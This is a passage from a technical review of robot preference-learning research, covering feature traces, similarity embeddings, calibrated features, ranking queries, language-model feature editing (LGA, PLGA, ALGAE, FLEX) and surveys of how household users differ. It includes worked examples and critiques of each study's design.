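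The researchers then built rewards from the novices' features and compared them with rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. The rewards built from the novices' features did better, even though the comparison favoured the demonstrations. However, an expert gave the corrections that set the weights, so the study doesn't show that novices can teach a whole reward this way.

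People who taught all three features better than average were more certain, before they saw the results, that the robot had learned correctly. If that holds in a larger sample, a robot could ask its teachers how sure they are. By contrast, no measure in the rental-home study by Morris and colleagues reliably predicted whose reports were accurate.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* acknowledges that participants taught only features they had been told about. Someone who has just pushed a robot arm away from a laptop probably knows what she was correcting. But to give a trace, she also has to know where the feature is strongest and where it fades out, which is easy for a laptop but hard for something like comfort.

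### Asking which movements are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, tried to avoid the need to name or locate a feature. The robot shows a person three movements and asks which two are most similar. From many such answers it trains an embedding, a network that turns each movement into a short list of numbers, so that movements the person finds similar get similar numbers. For each answer, training reduces this loss:

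loss = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + margin, 0)

Here A and P are the two similar movements, N is the odd one out, and d is the squared distance between two movements' numbers. The loss is zero when A is closer to P than to N by at least the margin. Either of the similar movements could be A, so the method calculates the loss both ways and adds the results.

In an invented example, three paths cross the table. Two pass the laptop at a distance of 30 centimetres, one on the left and one on the right, and the third goes straight over it. Ana, who worries about laptops, says that the two detours are most alike. The accompanying table shows the loss from her answer for three possible embeddings. Each embedding gives each path a single number, in units of 10 centimetres, and the loss uses a margin of 1.

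| Embedding | Left detour | Right detour | Straight over | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | −3 | 3 | 0 | 56 |
| Distance from laptop | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | 11 | 11 | 8 | 0 |

Sideways position puts the detours at opposite ends, so d is 36 between them and 9 from each to the straight path. Each ordering gives a loss of 36 − 9 + 1 = 28. Ana's answer rules this embedding out, but it fits both distance from the laptop and path length. To tell which she is using, the robot needs to ask another question. It could show her the left detour, the straight path and a third path that wanders for 1.1 metres and then crosses the laptop. If she pairs the two paths that cross the laptop, she is judging by distance from it, and if she pairs the two long ones, she is judging by length.

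Sorting the paths doesn't show which ones she wants, so the robot then asks which movement she prefers in pairs of movements, and uses her answers to learn a reward from the embedding's numbers. One embedding is meant to serve many people with different preferences.

This took a lot of data with simulated people, whose four features the researchers knew. On a simulated arm, an embedding trained on 100 answers led to rewards no better than those from a random network, but one trained on 1,000 answers beat every alternative. Random networks often beat networks trained on preferences, probably because the preference data contained accidental patterns that later misled the learner.

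The user study used a simulated arm and had ten participants aged 20 to 28, mostly with technical backgrounds. The researchers explained the two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one embedding on all 1,000 answers. They then assigned each person a preference, such as keeping the mug high because of smoke in the kitchen, and asked 100 preference questions.

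The embedding predicted the two features about twice as well as a random network did, and it led to more accurate rewards (p = 0.025). It worked about as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. That suggests strangers could answer most of the questions, so the method would require much less effort from each user. But all ten people had just heard the same explanation of the same two features, and Bobu and colleagues concede that they had almost "engineered" participants' representations. The result is therefore weak evidence that people share a representation without such help.

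The benefit was also much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle, and some struggled when two features implied different answers. If path 1 matches path 2 in height and path 3 in distance from the laptop, a person has to decide which feature matters more, and her preferences may then affect an answer that was supposed to be independent of them.

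### Alignment without the person's features

Similarity judgements also allow a different definition of alignment. The objective described earlier compares the robot's features with the person's, which nobody can observe. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, building on work in cognitive science, instead define a representation φ by the comparisons it implies:

S(φ) = all triplets (i, j, k) where d(φ(i), φ(j)) < d(φ(i), φ(k))

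The set S contains every triplet of videos (i, j, k) in which i is closer to j than to k. Two representations are aligned to the extent that their sets match. This definition doesn't refer to the person's features. Switching from metres to centimetres inflates the error in the earlier objective but leaves the triplets unchanged. With several features, their relative scales still matter, since a feature with a larger range has more influence on which videos are close.

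The person's full set of triplets is infinite, so Tian and colleagues use a sample. They also ask the person to rank three videos by preference instead of judging their similarity directly, and treat the best video as more similar to the second than to the third. This can treat equally good paths as similar even when they differ. With the weights used earlier, of −2 per metre and −10 on the laptop feature, the 1.1-metre detour scores −2.2, as does a 0.8-metre path that passes 24 centimetres from the laptop. The two paths are visibly different, but rankings against worse paths would tend to push them together in the embedding. The robot would need to tell them apart for another person who cares more about the laptop.

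This may not matter for a robot that serves one person with stable preferences, and it saves a round of questions. The method uses the rankings to adjust a vision model already trained on another dataset, then rewards the robot for producing videos that resemble a preferred demonstration in the adjusted representation. The model responded mainly to the robot's hand before the adjustment, and to the objects and the goal afterwards.

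The experiments used simulated people with known rewards. In a simple game, a robot had to push an object to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. With 150 ranked triplets, the method did as well as training on the true reward. In a second game, where the simulated person wanted the robot to push objects together instead of one at a time, the method's reward did better than the other learned rewards. These experiments support the learning method, but they don't test whether real people's rankings would reveal what matters to them.

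### When a feature matters only sometimes

All these methods assume that a feature's importance stays the same in every context, but a robot carrying a mug needs to avoid a laptop only when the mug is full. The robot could learn separate weights for full and empty mugs, but it would need new data for every combination of circumstances. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) keep the weights fixed and let the context change the features.

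They call the result a calibrated feature. A network takes the ordinary feature value and the robot's other information about the situation, and returns an adjusted value. When the mug is directly above the laptop, the adjusted laptop feature might stay at 0.3 if the mug is full and fall to zero if it is empty. With the same weights as before, the straight path scores −4.6 with a full mug and −1.6 with an empty one, while the detour scores −2.2 either way. The robot therefore takes the detour only when the mug is full. If the robot instead had to fit a single laptop weight to equal numbers of trips with each mug, that weight would be about −3.9 and the robot would always take the detour.

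To train the network, the robot shows the person two situations and asks which one better respects a particular feature. For the laptop feature, she might compare an empty mug near the laptop with a full mug at the same distance. She can also answer that they are equal, so the robot learns where the context makes no difference. The robot then learns the trade-offs between features from ordinary preference questions.

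Naming the feature should also help distinguish a person who doesn't care about the laptop from one who was distracted, because a direct question gets her to consider it in every context. However, the question might also create a concern she didn't have.

With simulated people, calibrated features needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. That count excludes the earlier questions about context. Each method first received 100 training answers when context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected three. In the one-feature case, the calibrated method was also given the feature to ask about. Its lead was smaller when context affected all three.

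The user study is the first in this section in which people taught their own preferences. Twelve people aged 22 to 65 attended sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. After a practice round of 50 questions, they answered 100 about how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and 100 about how a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance from the stove. They then inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature and rated how well each matched what they wanted. One version was uncalibrated, and the other three were trained on the participant's first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers.

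Participants rated every calibrated version above the uncalibrated one. Ratings were higher with 50 answers than with 25, but levelled off after that. Asking participants is a reasonable way to measure success, since nobody else knows their true preferences. But the uncalibrated feature was easy to beat because it could not respond to sharpness or heat at all. A harder test would have compared each person's calibrated feature with another participant's.

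The 12 participants often disagreed. For distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same thing and the other six described five variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. Two participants chosen at random would therefore fall in the same group 24% of the time for distance from a person and 32% of the time for the stove. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from what people said, and coarser groups would raise both figures. Still, this is direct evidence that people can share a feature and a context but want different relationships between them.

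### Ranking movements in a space learned beforehand

Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, start from a representation the robot already has and look for the behaviour a particular person likes best. For an arm that hands over objects, they sampled 1,000 handover movements and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each movement into four numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. The robot assumes a person's reward is a weighted sum of these four numbers, and repeatedly asks the person to rank three movements.

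Choosing which three movements to show is difficult. One standard method, information gain, picks movements that would score equally under the robot's current estimate, because the person's ranking of them gives the robot the most information. These movements are usually easy to tell apart. But as the estimate improves, movements that score equally under it become mediocre for the person too, so she sees no sign that the robot is learning. Another method, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws movements at random from a distribution and shifts the distribution towards the ones she ranks highly. The movements get better, but they often look so similar that her rankings become unreliable.

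Dennler and colleagues combine the two in CMA-ES-IG. The robot draws many candidates from the cloud, divides them into as many clusters as it has movements to show, and shows the movement at the centre of each. After each ranking, it updates the cloud and its estimate of the weights.

In simulation, information gain recovered the weights more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when the representation had four numbers, averaging 0.93 against 0.88 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. With 32 numbers, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate, at 0.52 against 0.37. CMA-ES-IG also showed better movements at every representation size. With 32 numbers, it took about five milliseconds to choose a question, while information gain took over six seconds.

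Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 then taught two real robots according to their own taste. A robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made happy, sad or angry gestures. Each person used all three methods on both robots and rated them from 0 to 8. At the end of each half they also ranked the methods, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst.

| Method | Robot adapted to me | Easy to use | Average rank |
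|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

The overall ranking was clear, although CMA-ES-IG was not significantly easier to use than information gain. Information gain came last even though it recovered simulated users' weights most accurately at this size of representation. People evidently care about what they see while they teach, and a method that bores or discourages them will get fewer answers. These results measure the teaching experience, but the study did not separately test whether the final handover was the one each person would have chosen.

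Rankings also can't add anything that the autoencoder left out. Its input was a sequence of joint positions, so the four numbers couldn't represent how full the cup was or where the person was sitting. The researchers also stretched or compressed every handover to nine seconds, so a participant who wanted the whole handover to be faster had no way to get that, even though Dennler and colleagues give the example of one user who wants an item as quickly as possible and another who prefers caution.

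### What each method asks for and what it recovers

| Input | What each participant gave | What the robot could learn | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Pushes during four tasks | Whether a push concerned a known feature | Assigned |
| Feature traces | 10 traces per feature | A new feature | Assigned |
| Similarity questions | 100 answers, pooled across ten people | A shared set of features | Assigned, with features explained |
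| Questions about context | 100 answers per feature | How context changes a known feature | Own, for features the researchers chose |
| Rankings | Repeated rankings of three movements | Weights on existing features | Own |

Cara's wish for the mug to arrive with its handle towards her illustrates these differences. If she twists the robot's wrist, which takes her almost no effort, the robot may detect that none of its known features explains the twist, but it won't be able to tell what she wanted. She could use traces to teach it about the handle in about ten movements, if she knows that the handle's direction is what bothers her and the robot can sense where it points. Questions about context would help only after that, perhaps to teach the robot that the handle matters more when the mug is hot. Rankings would help only if the learned space already distinguished one wrist angle from another.

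Of the methods here, only similarity questions might discover the handle without anyone naming it. The movements she compares would have to differ in where the handle points, and she would have to sort them by that difference. If the robot pools answers from many people to spare her effort, it is more likely to miss an unusual concern like hers, because her few answers about handles may be lost among hundreds about laptops.

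A robot could use a pooled representation for common concerns, then learn from traces whatever a later push reveals to be missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* includes both the push and the traces in its algorithm, but the novices in its study started with a feature to teach. The study therefore did not test whether they could work out what dissatisfied them about the robot's behavior and give a useful trace for it.

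## Robot studies that elicit features through language

Cara could tell the robot to turn the mug's handle towards her. One sentence would take her far less effort than ten careful feature traces, and it could work even if the robot had never kept track of a handle before. But people leave a lot out. "Keep the mug away from the laptop" gives no distance, and "bring me my coffee" leaves out the laptop entirely. Several research groups have therefore used large language models to fill in the missing details.

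### A first guess from the instruction

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced language-guided abstraction (LGA), which simplifies a scene to only what matters for the task. Vision software first turns the camera image into a list of objects and colours. A language model, GPT-4, then marks each item as possibly relevant to the instruction or not. The software uses these answers to produce a mask, a black image that shows only the relevant objects, as white patches. The robot learns to imitate demonstrations from the mask and never receives the instruction itself.

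A water bottle looks much like a soda can on a mask, so a four-legged robot with an arm could throw away other drinks after one demonstration with a can. Most of its failures happened because the vision software detected an object but described it badly.

In a larger simulated test, a robot arm had to handle 29 types of object in 81 colours and textures, with instructions such as "something to drink water out of". Eighteen people from around MIT listed the relevant features for these instructions, once from scratch and once by editing GPT-4's list. Robots trained on GPT-4's unedited lists performed about as well as robots trained on human ones, and people spent much less time editing GPT-4's list than writing their own.

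Three of the researchers decided which objects were correct for each instruction, so the result shows that GPT-4's choices of drinking vessels largely match theirs. That is probably good enough for cups. Masks are less useful for the mug task, because they show where the laptop is but not how far the cup is tilting or how fast it approaches someone. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only features visible in a single scene.

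### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

A person shows a robot how to throw away a can, walking across a shirt on the floor in one demonstration and around a drill in another. LGA removes both objects from the robot's representation of the scene because neither is relevant to throwing away a can. The two scenes then look identical to the robot even though the routes differ, so it can't learn when to make the detour.

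*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (PLGA; Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) infers preferences from pairs of demonstrations that follow different paths even though LGA produces the same mask for both. PLGA tells GPT-4 what the two scenes share and how they differ, then asks which preferences might explain the different paths, with a score for each and a total of 1. If one preference stands out, such as "avoid electronics", GPT-4 goes through the list of objects again with that preference added. A four-legged robot using this method avoided a laptop, although its demonstrations had contained only a drill.

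If no explanation stands out, the robot asks the person. It decides by calculating the entropy of the scores, which is higher when they are more evenly spread:

entropy = − Σ score · ln(score)

If GPT-4 scores electronics at 0.85, sharp objects at 0.10 and valuable objects at 0.05, the entropy is 0.52. This is below the threshold of 1.0, so the robot goes ahead without asking. If four explanations have equal scores, the entropy is 1.39 and the robot asks.

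GPT-4 is told only that the two routes differed, so a person who walked around the drill and a person who walked over to pick it up would prompt the same question. A drill also differs from a shirt in many ways, so someone who avoids hard objects for fear of tripping would give the same demonstrations as someone who protects electronics. "Avoid electronics" would suit the person afraid of tripping if the next obstacle were a laptop, but not if it were a toolbox.

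In simulation, the researchers tested PLGA on nine hidden preferences, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a stove when it is hot. PLGA tended to do better than LGA and ordinary imitation, but the advantage was statistically significant for only four of the nine. The researchers had chosen preferences they expected most people to share, which should be easiest for a language model to infer.

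The user study came closer to eliciting personal preferences. Twelve people read short background stories, such as one in which guests were coming to dinner, and described what they would want the robot to do. They also tried editing GPT-4's list of relevant features by hand. They found describing a preference much less frustrating and effortful than editing the list, and robots trained on their descriptions did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's predictions.

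Peng and colleagues scored each robot against the list that the same participant had edited, so the study shows that a short description can stand in for a long list made by the same person in the same session. It doesn't show whether either would match what the person wanted from a robot in their own kitchen. The researchers also found that GPT-4's scores had higher entropy for personal matters, such as a favourite food, than for the generic preferences in the simulation, but they chose the threshold of 1.0 after seeing those scores and did not test it on new tasks.

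### From objects to movements

A third method, ALGAE, can find features of a movement as well as objects. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) start with a robot whose only feature is its distance from the goal. The robot learns a weight for this feature, plans its best path and carries the mug straight over the laptop. A newer language model, GPT-4o, receives this path and the person's demonstration as lists of numbers. It identifies one feature that explains what the person did better, such as distance from the laptop, and writes a few lines of code for it. The robot adds the feature, learns new weights and plans again, and the cycle repeats until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

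In a simulated mug task where the laptop mattered, ALGAE scored 0.90 after the researchers moved the goal, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. The score was 0.53 when GPT-4o proposed features from a description of the task alone, and 0.37 for a random path. The demonstration evidently helped a lot here, but it didn't help when the concern was distance from a person. In that case, ALGAE scored 0.66, and a version in which GPT-4o chose both features and weights without a demonstration scored 0.67.

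The right answer was also fairly easy to guess, because the researchers told GPT-4o that the arm was carrying a fragile cup that might slip, and listed only two objects, a laptop and a human. ALGAE decided when to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which a robot in a home would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead. They say that the method works only when the language model's assumptions agree with what the person wants. If Cara twisted the robot's wrist to bring the handle round, GPT-4o might well explain the movement as an attempt not to spill.

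### Adding, generalising and masking

ALGAE can only add features, but a feature list can also be too narrow or contain something irrelevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from an MIT laboratory, presents FLEX, a method that makes three kinds of edit in response to a typed correction. For example, a robot carrying coffee tracks its distance from the goal and from a bowl, and its user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

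1. **Add.** GPT-4o checks whether the existing features already cover the correction. They don't, so it names a new feature, distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** GPT-4o describes the purpose of the correction, such as protecting electronic devices from spills. It then compares each feature with that purpose, using a list of properties recorded for each object. The laptop's properties are rectangular, metal and electronic. Only the last fits the purpose, so the feature becomes distance from electronic objects and now covers a phone that nobody mentioned.
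3. **Mask.** GPT-4o considers each feature separately and decides whether the robot still needs it. The bowl has nothing to do with the task or the correction, so the bowl feature goes.

FLEX uses language only to decide which features matter, and the robot then learns their weights from demonstrations. Telling the robot to "stay even further away from the laptop" therefore has no effect on how strongly it avoids the laptop.

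Generalising involves the most guesswork. The user may have meant "don't ruin my work", which would cover a manuscript but not a pocket calculator. FLEX could not generalise this way unless somebody had recorded which objects hold the user's work.

The generalised feature can also have an unwanted side effect, because the example code that the researchers give GPT-4o averages a distance feature over all matching objects. With the laptop feature and weights used earlier, a path over the laptop incurs a penalty of 3 points when the laptop is the only device on the table. If someone puts five more devices at the far end, averaging cuts the penalty to a sixth, or 0.5 points. This is less than the 0.6-point penalty for the extra length of the detour, so the robot now carries the coffee over the laptop. Adding the values instead of averaging them would avoid this.

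The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives on a small grid, where a robot had to avoid things like a hot stove. ALGAE could only add features, a second method could only delete them from a long starting list, and in the third, GPT-4o rewrote the whole list in a single step. Each scenario needed a different combination of edits, and the scores use the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | ALGAE | Delete only | One-step rewrite | FLEX |
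|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's operations, so methods without those operations predictably did worse. The one-step rewrite is a fairer comparison because it could make any edit, and its results were erratic. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model might need less step-by-step guidance.

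In the kitchen version, three scenarios start with the same two features and the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove", but call for different edits. In one, the robot should extend its caution to all heat sources, and in another only to the stove. The words alone cannot determine which edit is right. That also depends on the scene, or on someone's decision about what the speaker meant.

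Each operation also made errors when the researchers ran it on its own, at rates of 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, all three operations would succeed about 83% of the time. FLEX's high scores suggest that many such errors do little harm, at least on a small grid.

### Five corrections in a row

A longer test with a simulated arm shows why a robot might need all three operations over time. In the coffee version, the user sees only a bowl at first and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. A laptop then appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. When the bowl is later beside the laptop, going near the bowl would also bring the robot near the laptop, so the user tells it to ignore the bowl.

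Next, a phone appears right by the laptop. The robot keeps the coffee away from both, which satisfies the user, but only because it is avoiding the laptop. When someone takes the laptop away, the robot carries the coffee over the phone. Until then, watching the robot could not have revealed the gap in its representation.

FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well as the objects changed. The other methods picked up irrelevant features and got worse. Apparently FLEX often generalised from the laptop before the phone appeared, which is unwarranted unless the user cares about all electronics, in which case it helps.

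Twelve people then gave corrections of their own, five of them with little or no experience of robots. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the delete-only method on three different tasks, one per method: keeping coffee away from electronics, a candle away from flammable things and a bowling ball away from fragile things. At every stage, participants watched the robot's current path and a goal path, and typed a correction. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding what they wanted and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than the delete-only method only for understanding what they wanted. The three methods did not differ significantly in ease of use.

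All these tests were run in simulation because some of the rival methods moved the arm erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. Ordinary people's wording was therefore good enough to select the features, but experts supplied the movements that set the weights.

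### Asking about a neglected feature

Users have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it. Merker and colleagues built a robot that instead looks for gaps in the demonstrations and asks about them. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. Someone who demonstrates the mug task ten times might hold the cup within a few degrees of upright every time, but pass the laptop at 5 centimetres on one trip and 40 on the next. This variation suggests that they weren't controlling the cup's distance from the laptop.

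Tilt and distance vary on different scales, so the robot needs to know how much variation is normal for each. The researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when a demonstrator attended to it and when they ignored it. The robot uses these records to score every set of features that the person might have neglected:

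P(neglected set | variances) ∝ P(neglected set) · Π P(variance of each feature | neglected or not)

The symbol Π means multiplying the probabilities for all the features. In an invented example, the variation in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.8 if the person neglected the laptop and 0.1 if they attended to it. The cup's steady tilt has a likelihood of 0.03 if they neglected the tilt and 0.6 if they attended to it. All four possible sets of attended features are equally probable beforehand.

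| Neglected features | Combined likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 11% |
| Laptop distance | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 85% |
| Tilt | 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 | under 1% |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 | 4% |

The robot would then say, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and request more demonstrations. It has to ask because a person's demonstrations vary in the same way whether they don't care about a feature or aren't paying attention to it. It never asks about features that the language-model filter described earlier has removed, and these can include something unusual that the person cares about.

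The test would also fail if the laptop stood in a far corner throughout. Its feature would not vary at all, so the demonstrator would appear to be controlling it carefully, unless the simulated demonstrators had the same layout, in which case the test would provide no evidence either way.

In simulation, the robot received ten initial demonstrations and up to five more. It usually recovered the reward faster when it asked about the flagged feature than when it asked about random ones. Height above the table was an exception. Paths that did well on the other three features often stayed low too, so the robot's behaviour was already good and a question could improve it little.

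### What the question changed

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed the path it would take, and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. That feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task in each condition, and the researchers added these to a fixed set of initial demonstrations before learning the reward.

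The study tested whether naming a known gap helps people fill it. It did not test the variance method on people, because the robot always named the right feature. The participants had not neglected anything themselves, since the gap was in the fixed set.

It appeared to help, as measured by the change in how good the robot's chosen paths were on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main comparison, the researchers reweighted the demonstrations only when the robot had named a feature. With reweighting, the learning method treats the new demonstrations as informative mainly about the named feature, and the initial ones as informative mainly about the other features.

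| Request | Reweighted? | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Robot names the feature | Yes | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature | No | −0.017 |
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its path | No | −0.016 |

The largest gain was only about 2% of the scale, and it depended on the reweighting. Without it, the explained condition was no better than the others, and the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. With all three conditions reweighted, the explained one still did best, but the differences were no longer significant.

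Merker and colleagues have a good reason for reweighting only one condition, because a robot can reasonably assume that people attended to the laptop if it has just asked them to, but not if they were free to concentrate on anything. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the measured gain came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. A study of 12 people can't settle whether the question also made the demonstrations more useful.

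The question changed what people did. Most reported emphasising the named feature, whereas people who had watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem. When the robot asked about distance from a person, participants also became less consistent about the laptop, with more than three times the spread they had without guidance. This fits the assumption behind the reweighting, that people attend less to features the robot didn't mention.

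Participants did not find the explained condition significantly less work. Five preferred it, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked watching said it gave them a concrete path to fix, so it might help for a robot to offer both kinds of guidance.

### Whose goals the robots learned

In the FLEX and Merker studies, every participant had the same goals. Merker and colleagues told people to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people, and reminded them before each condition. The other language studies vary in whether all participants had the same goals.

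| Study | Participants | Source of the goals | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGA | 18 | Assigned instructions | Researchers' lists of objects |
| PLGA, simulation | None | Researchers | Researchers' preferences |
| PLGA, user study | 12 | Participants, within assigned stories | Each participant's own list |
| ALGAE | None | Researchers | Researchers' features |
| FLEX | 12 | Assigned goal path | Researchers' reward and participants' ratings |
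| Merker and colleagues | 12 | Four assigned goals | Equal weight on all four |

The researchers needed an agreed answer to calculate how close the robot came, and assigning goals provided one. But this design tests only whether a method can recover a representation that the researchers already know. Twelve people with the same goal provide twelve attempts at the same problem, so the results would look much the same whether people ordinarily agreed completely about coffee and laptops or hardly at all. As in the study of feature traces, participants also did not have to work out for themselves what bothered them.

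Only the PLGA user study let people supply their own preferences. It compared methods and averaged scores over participants, so its scores don't show how much those preferences differed. Training a robot on one participant's description and scoring it against another's list would have shown whether it mattered whose description the robot was trained on.

The Merker study does contain some accidental evidence of differences between people. Participants had the same goals and heard the same words, but they understood "distance to the laptop" in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer to the laptop than they had without guidance, while others moved as far away as they could. The spread between participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it, but the average hardly changed. If a robot pooled demonstrations like these, its variance test could wrongly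 indicate that people were neglecting the feature. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people pictures of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

### The language model as a stand-in for people

All these methods use a language model's assumptions about people, though at different points. The assumptions determine which objects LGA treats as relevant and which hidden preference PLGA treats as most likely. They also affect how far FLEX extends a correction and which features Merker's robot may ask about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that a model's common sense works well for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

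PLGA also relies on GPT-4 to estimate how much people vary, because the robot asks a question only when the scores are spread out. If GPT-4 underestimates this variation, its scores will be too concentrated and the robot will not ask when it should. For example, of the people who walk around a drill, perhaps half are protecting electronics, 30% are avoiding sharp things and 20% are afraid of tripping. Accurate scores would have an entropy of 1.03, just enough to trigger a question. If GPT-4 instead gave 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the entropy would be 0.39. The robot would then assume "avoid electronics" without asking, and be wrong about half of these people.

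Murthy and colleagues provide some early evidence of this kind of narrowness. They tested five pairs of small language models. One model in each pair had received alignment training, which is further training on human or AI judgements of which answers are better. They had each model imitate a population, either by making its answers more random or by giving it a different persona each time, with an age, an occupation and a home town. In one task, the models picked a colour for each of 199 words. In the other, they answered Marti and colleagues' questions about finches and politicians.

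The colour task asked each question twice to distinguish disagreement between people from indecision within one person. People's answers differed more from other people's than from their own repeated answers, and no simulated population matched them on this measure. In the similarity task, the estimated probability that people held more than one concept was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored far lower, although a few without alignment training reached the human level. On average, alignment training reduced diversity in both tasks.

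The simulated people disagreed on individual similarity questions at least as often as real people do. But they rarely formed groups with a shared view, so their disagreements looked more like noise. Personas increased diversity less than unrelated or scrambled sentences did, which suggests that the personas did little to evoke particular kinds of people.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models had only 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024. In Durstewitz's 2026 study of word associations, answers from a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also varied much less than people's. But neither study involved a physical task, and neither shows how well the best models of late 2026 represent variety.

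Imitating people also differs from describing them. Murthy and colleagues had models answer as individuals, whereas PLGA prompts GPT-4 to list possible preferences with scores. A model might list many reasons for avoiding a drill even if nearly all its simulated people gave the same one. PLGA's entropy check is mildly encouraging, since GPT-4's scores were more spread out for a favourite food than for a ripe tomato. The harder case is a user who doesn't share a common preference, because nothing about the task would suggest a need to ask.

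A designer could measure how often the robot's confident guesses are wrong by having it check a small random sample of them with the user. If users rejected one in ten of these guesses, the robot's scores would be too concentrated and it should ask more often. Checking one confident guess in twenty would probably annoy nobody, and over many households the answers would show which preferences the model wrongly assumes.

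## Surveys, datasets and field studies of differences among robot users

The more people differ in what they want from a robot, the more often its guess about a typical user will be wrong. Most of the direct evidence concerns tidying, because nearly everyone has views on where things go and researchers can collect those views online.

These data need careful reading because people's choices can differ for several reasons. Suppose Ana keeps her mugs beside the kettle and Ben keeps his in a cupboard. They might both care about easy reach and a clear worktop but weight them differently. Ben might consider a feature that Ana doesn't, such as whether a toddler can reach the mugs. Or they might have the same features and weights, including a preference for keeping everyday things handy, but Ana drinks more tea. The robot would need to learn something different in each case. Ben might also have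 put the mugs by the kettle if asked on another day.

### Where people put things

The largest of these datasets, from *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), records the judgments of 372 paid online workers. For each pairing of one of 268 kinds of object with one of 17 kinds of room, ten people sorted the room's furniture and appliances into three groups: places where the object belongs in a tidy house, places where it might lie about in an untidy one, and places where nobody would expect it.

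Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, conventionally a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6. People agreed most about sports equipment, tools and stationery, and least about fruit, medicine and packaged food.

Even this modest result overstates agreement, because the calculation kept only the eight answers out of each ten that agreed best. If eight people put cereal in the cupboard and two put it on the counter, 29 of the 45 possible pairs of people agree, or 64%. Dropping the two dissenters raises agreement to 100% and hides the fact that one person in five disagreed. The instructions also asked where an object would go in "a clean house", not in the worker's own house, so the answers probably reflect convention more than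 personal taste.

Housekeep shows only that people make different choices. It treats a place as correct if more than half of the annotators accept it, so a robot can score perfectly while choosing places that a large minority reject. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) goes further and merges the annotators from four of the simulated homes into a single user, whose preferred place for each object is the one the annotators accepted most often. For example, pans go in the top cabinet, and a robot gets no credit for choosing another place that some annotators accepted. This makes testing easier but discards the disagreement a personalised robot would have to handle.

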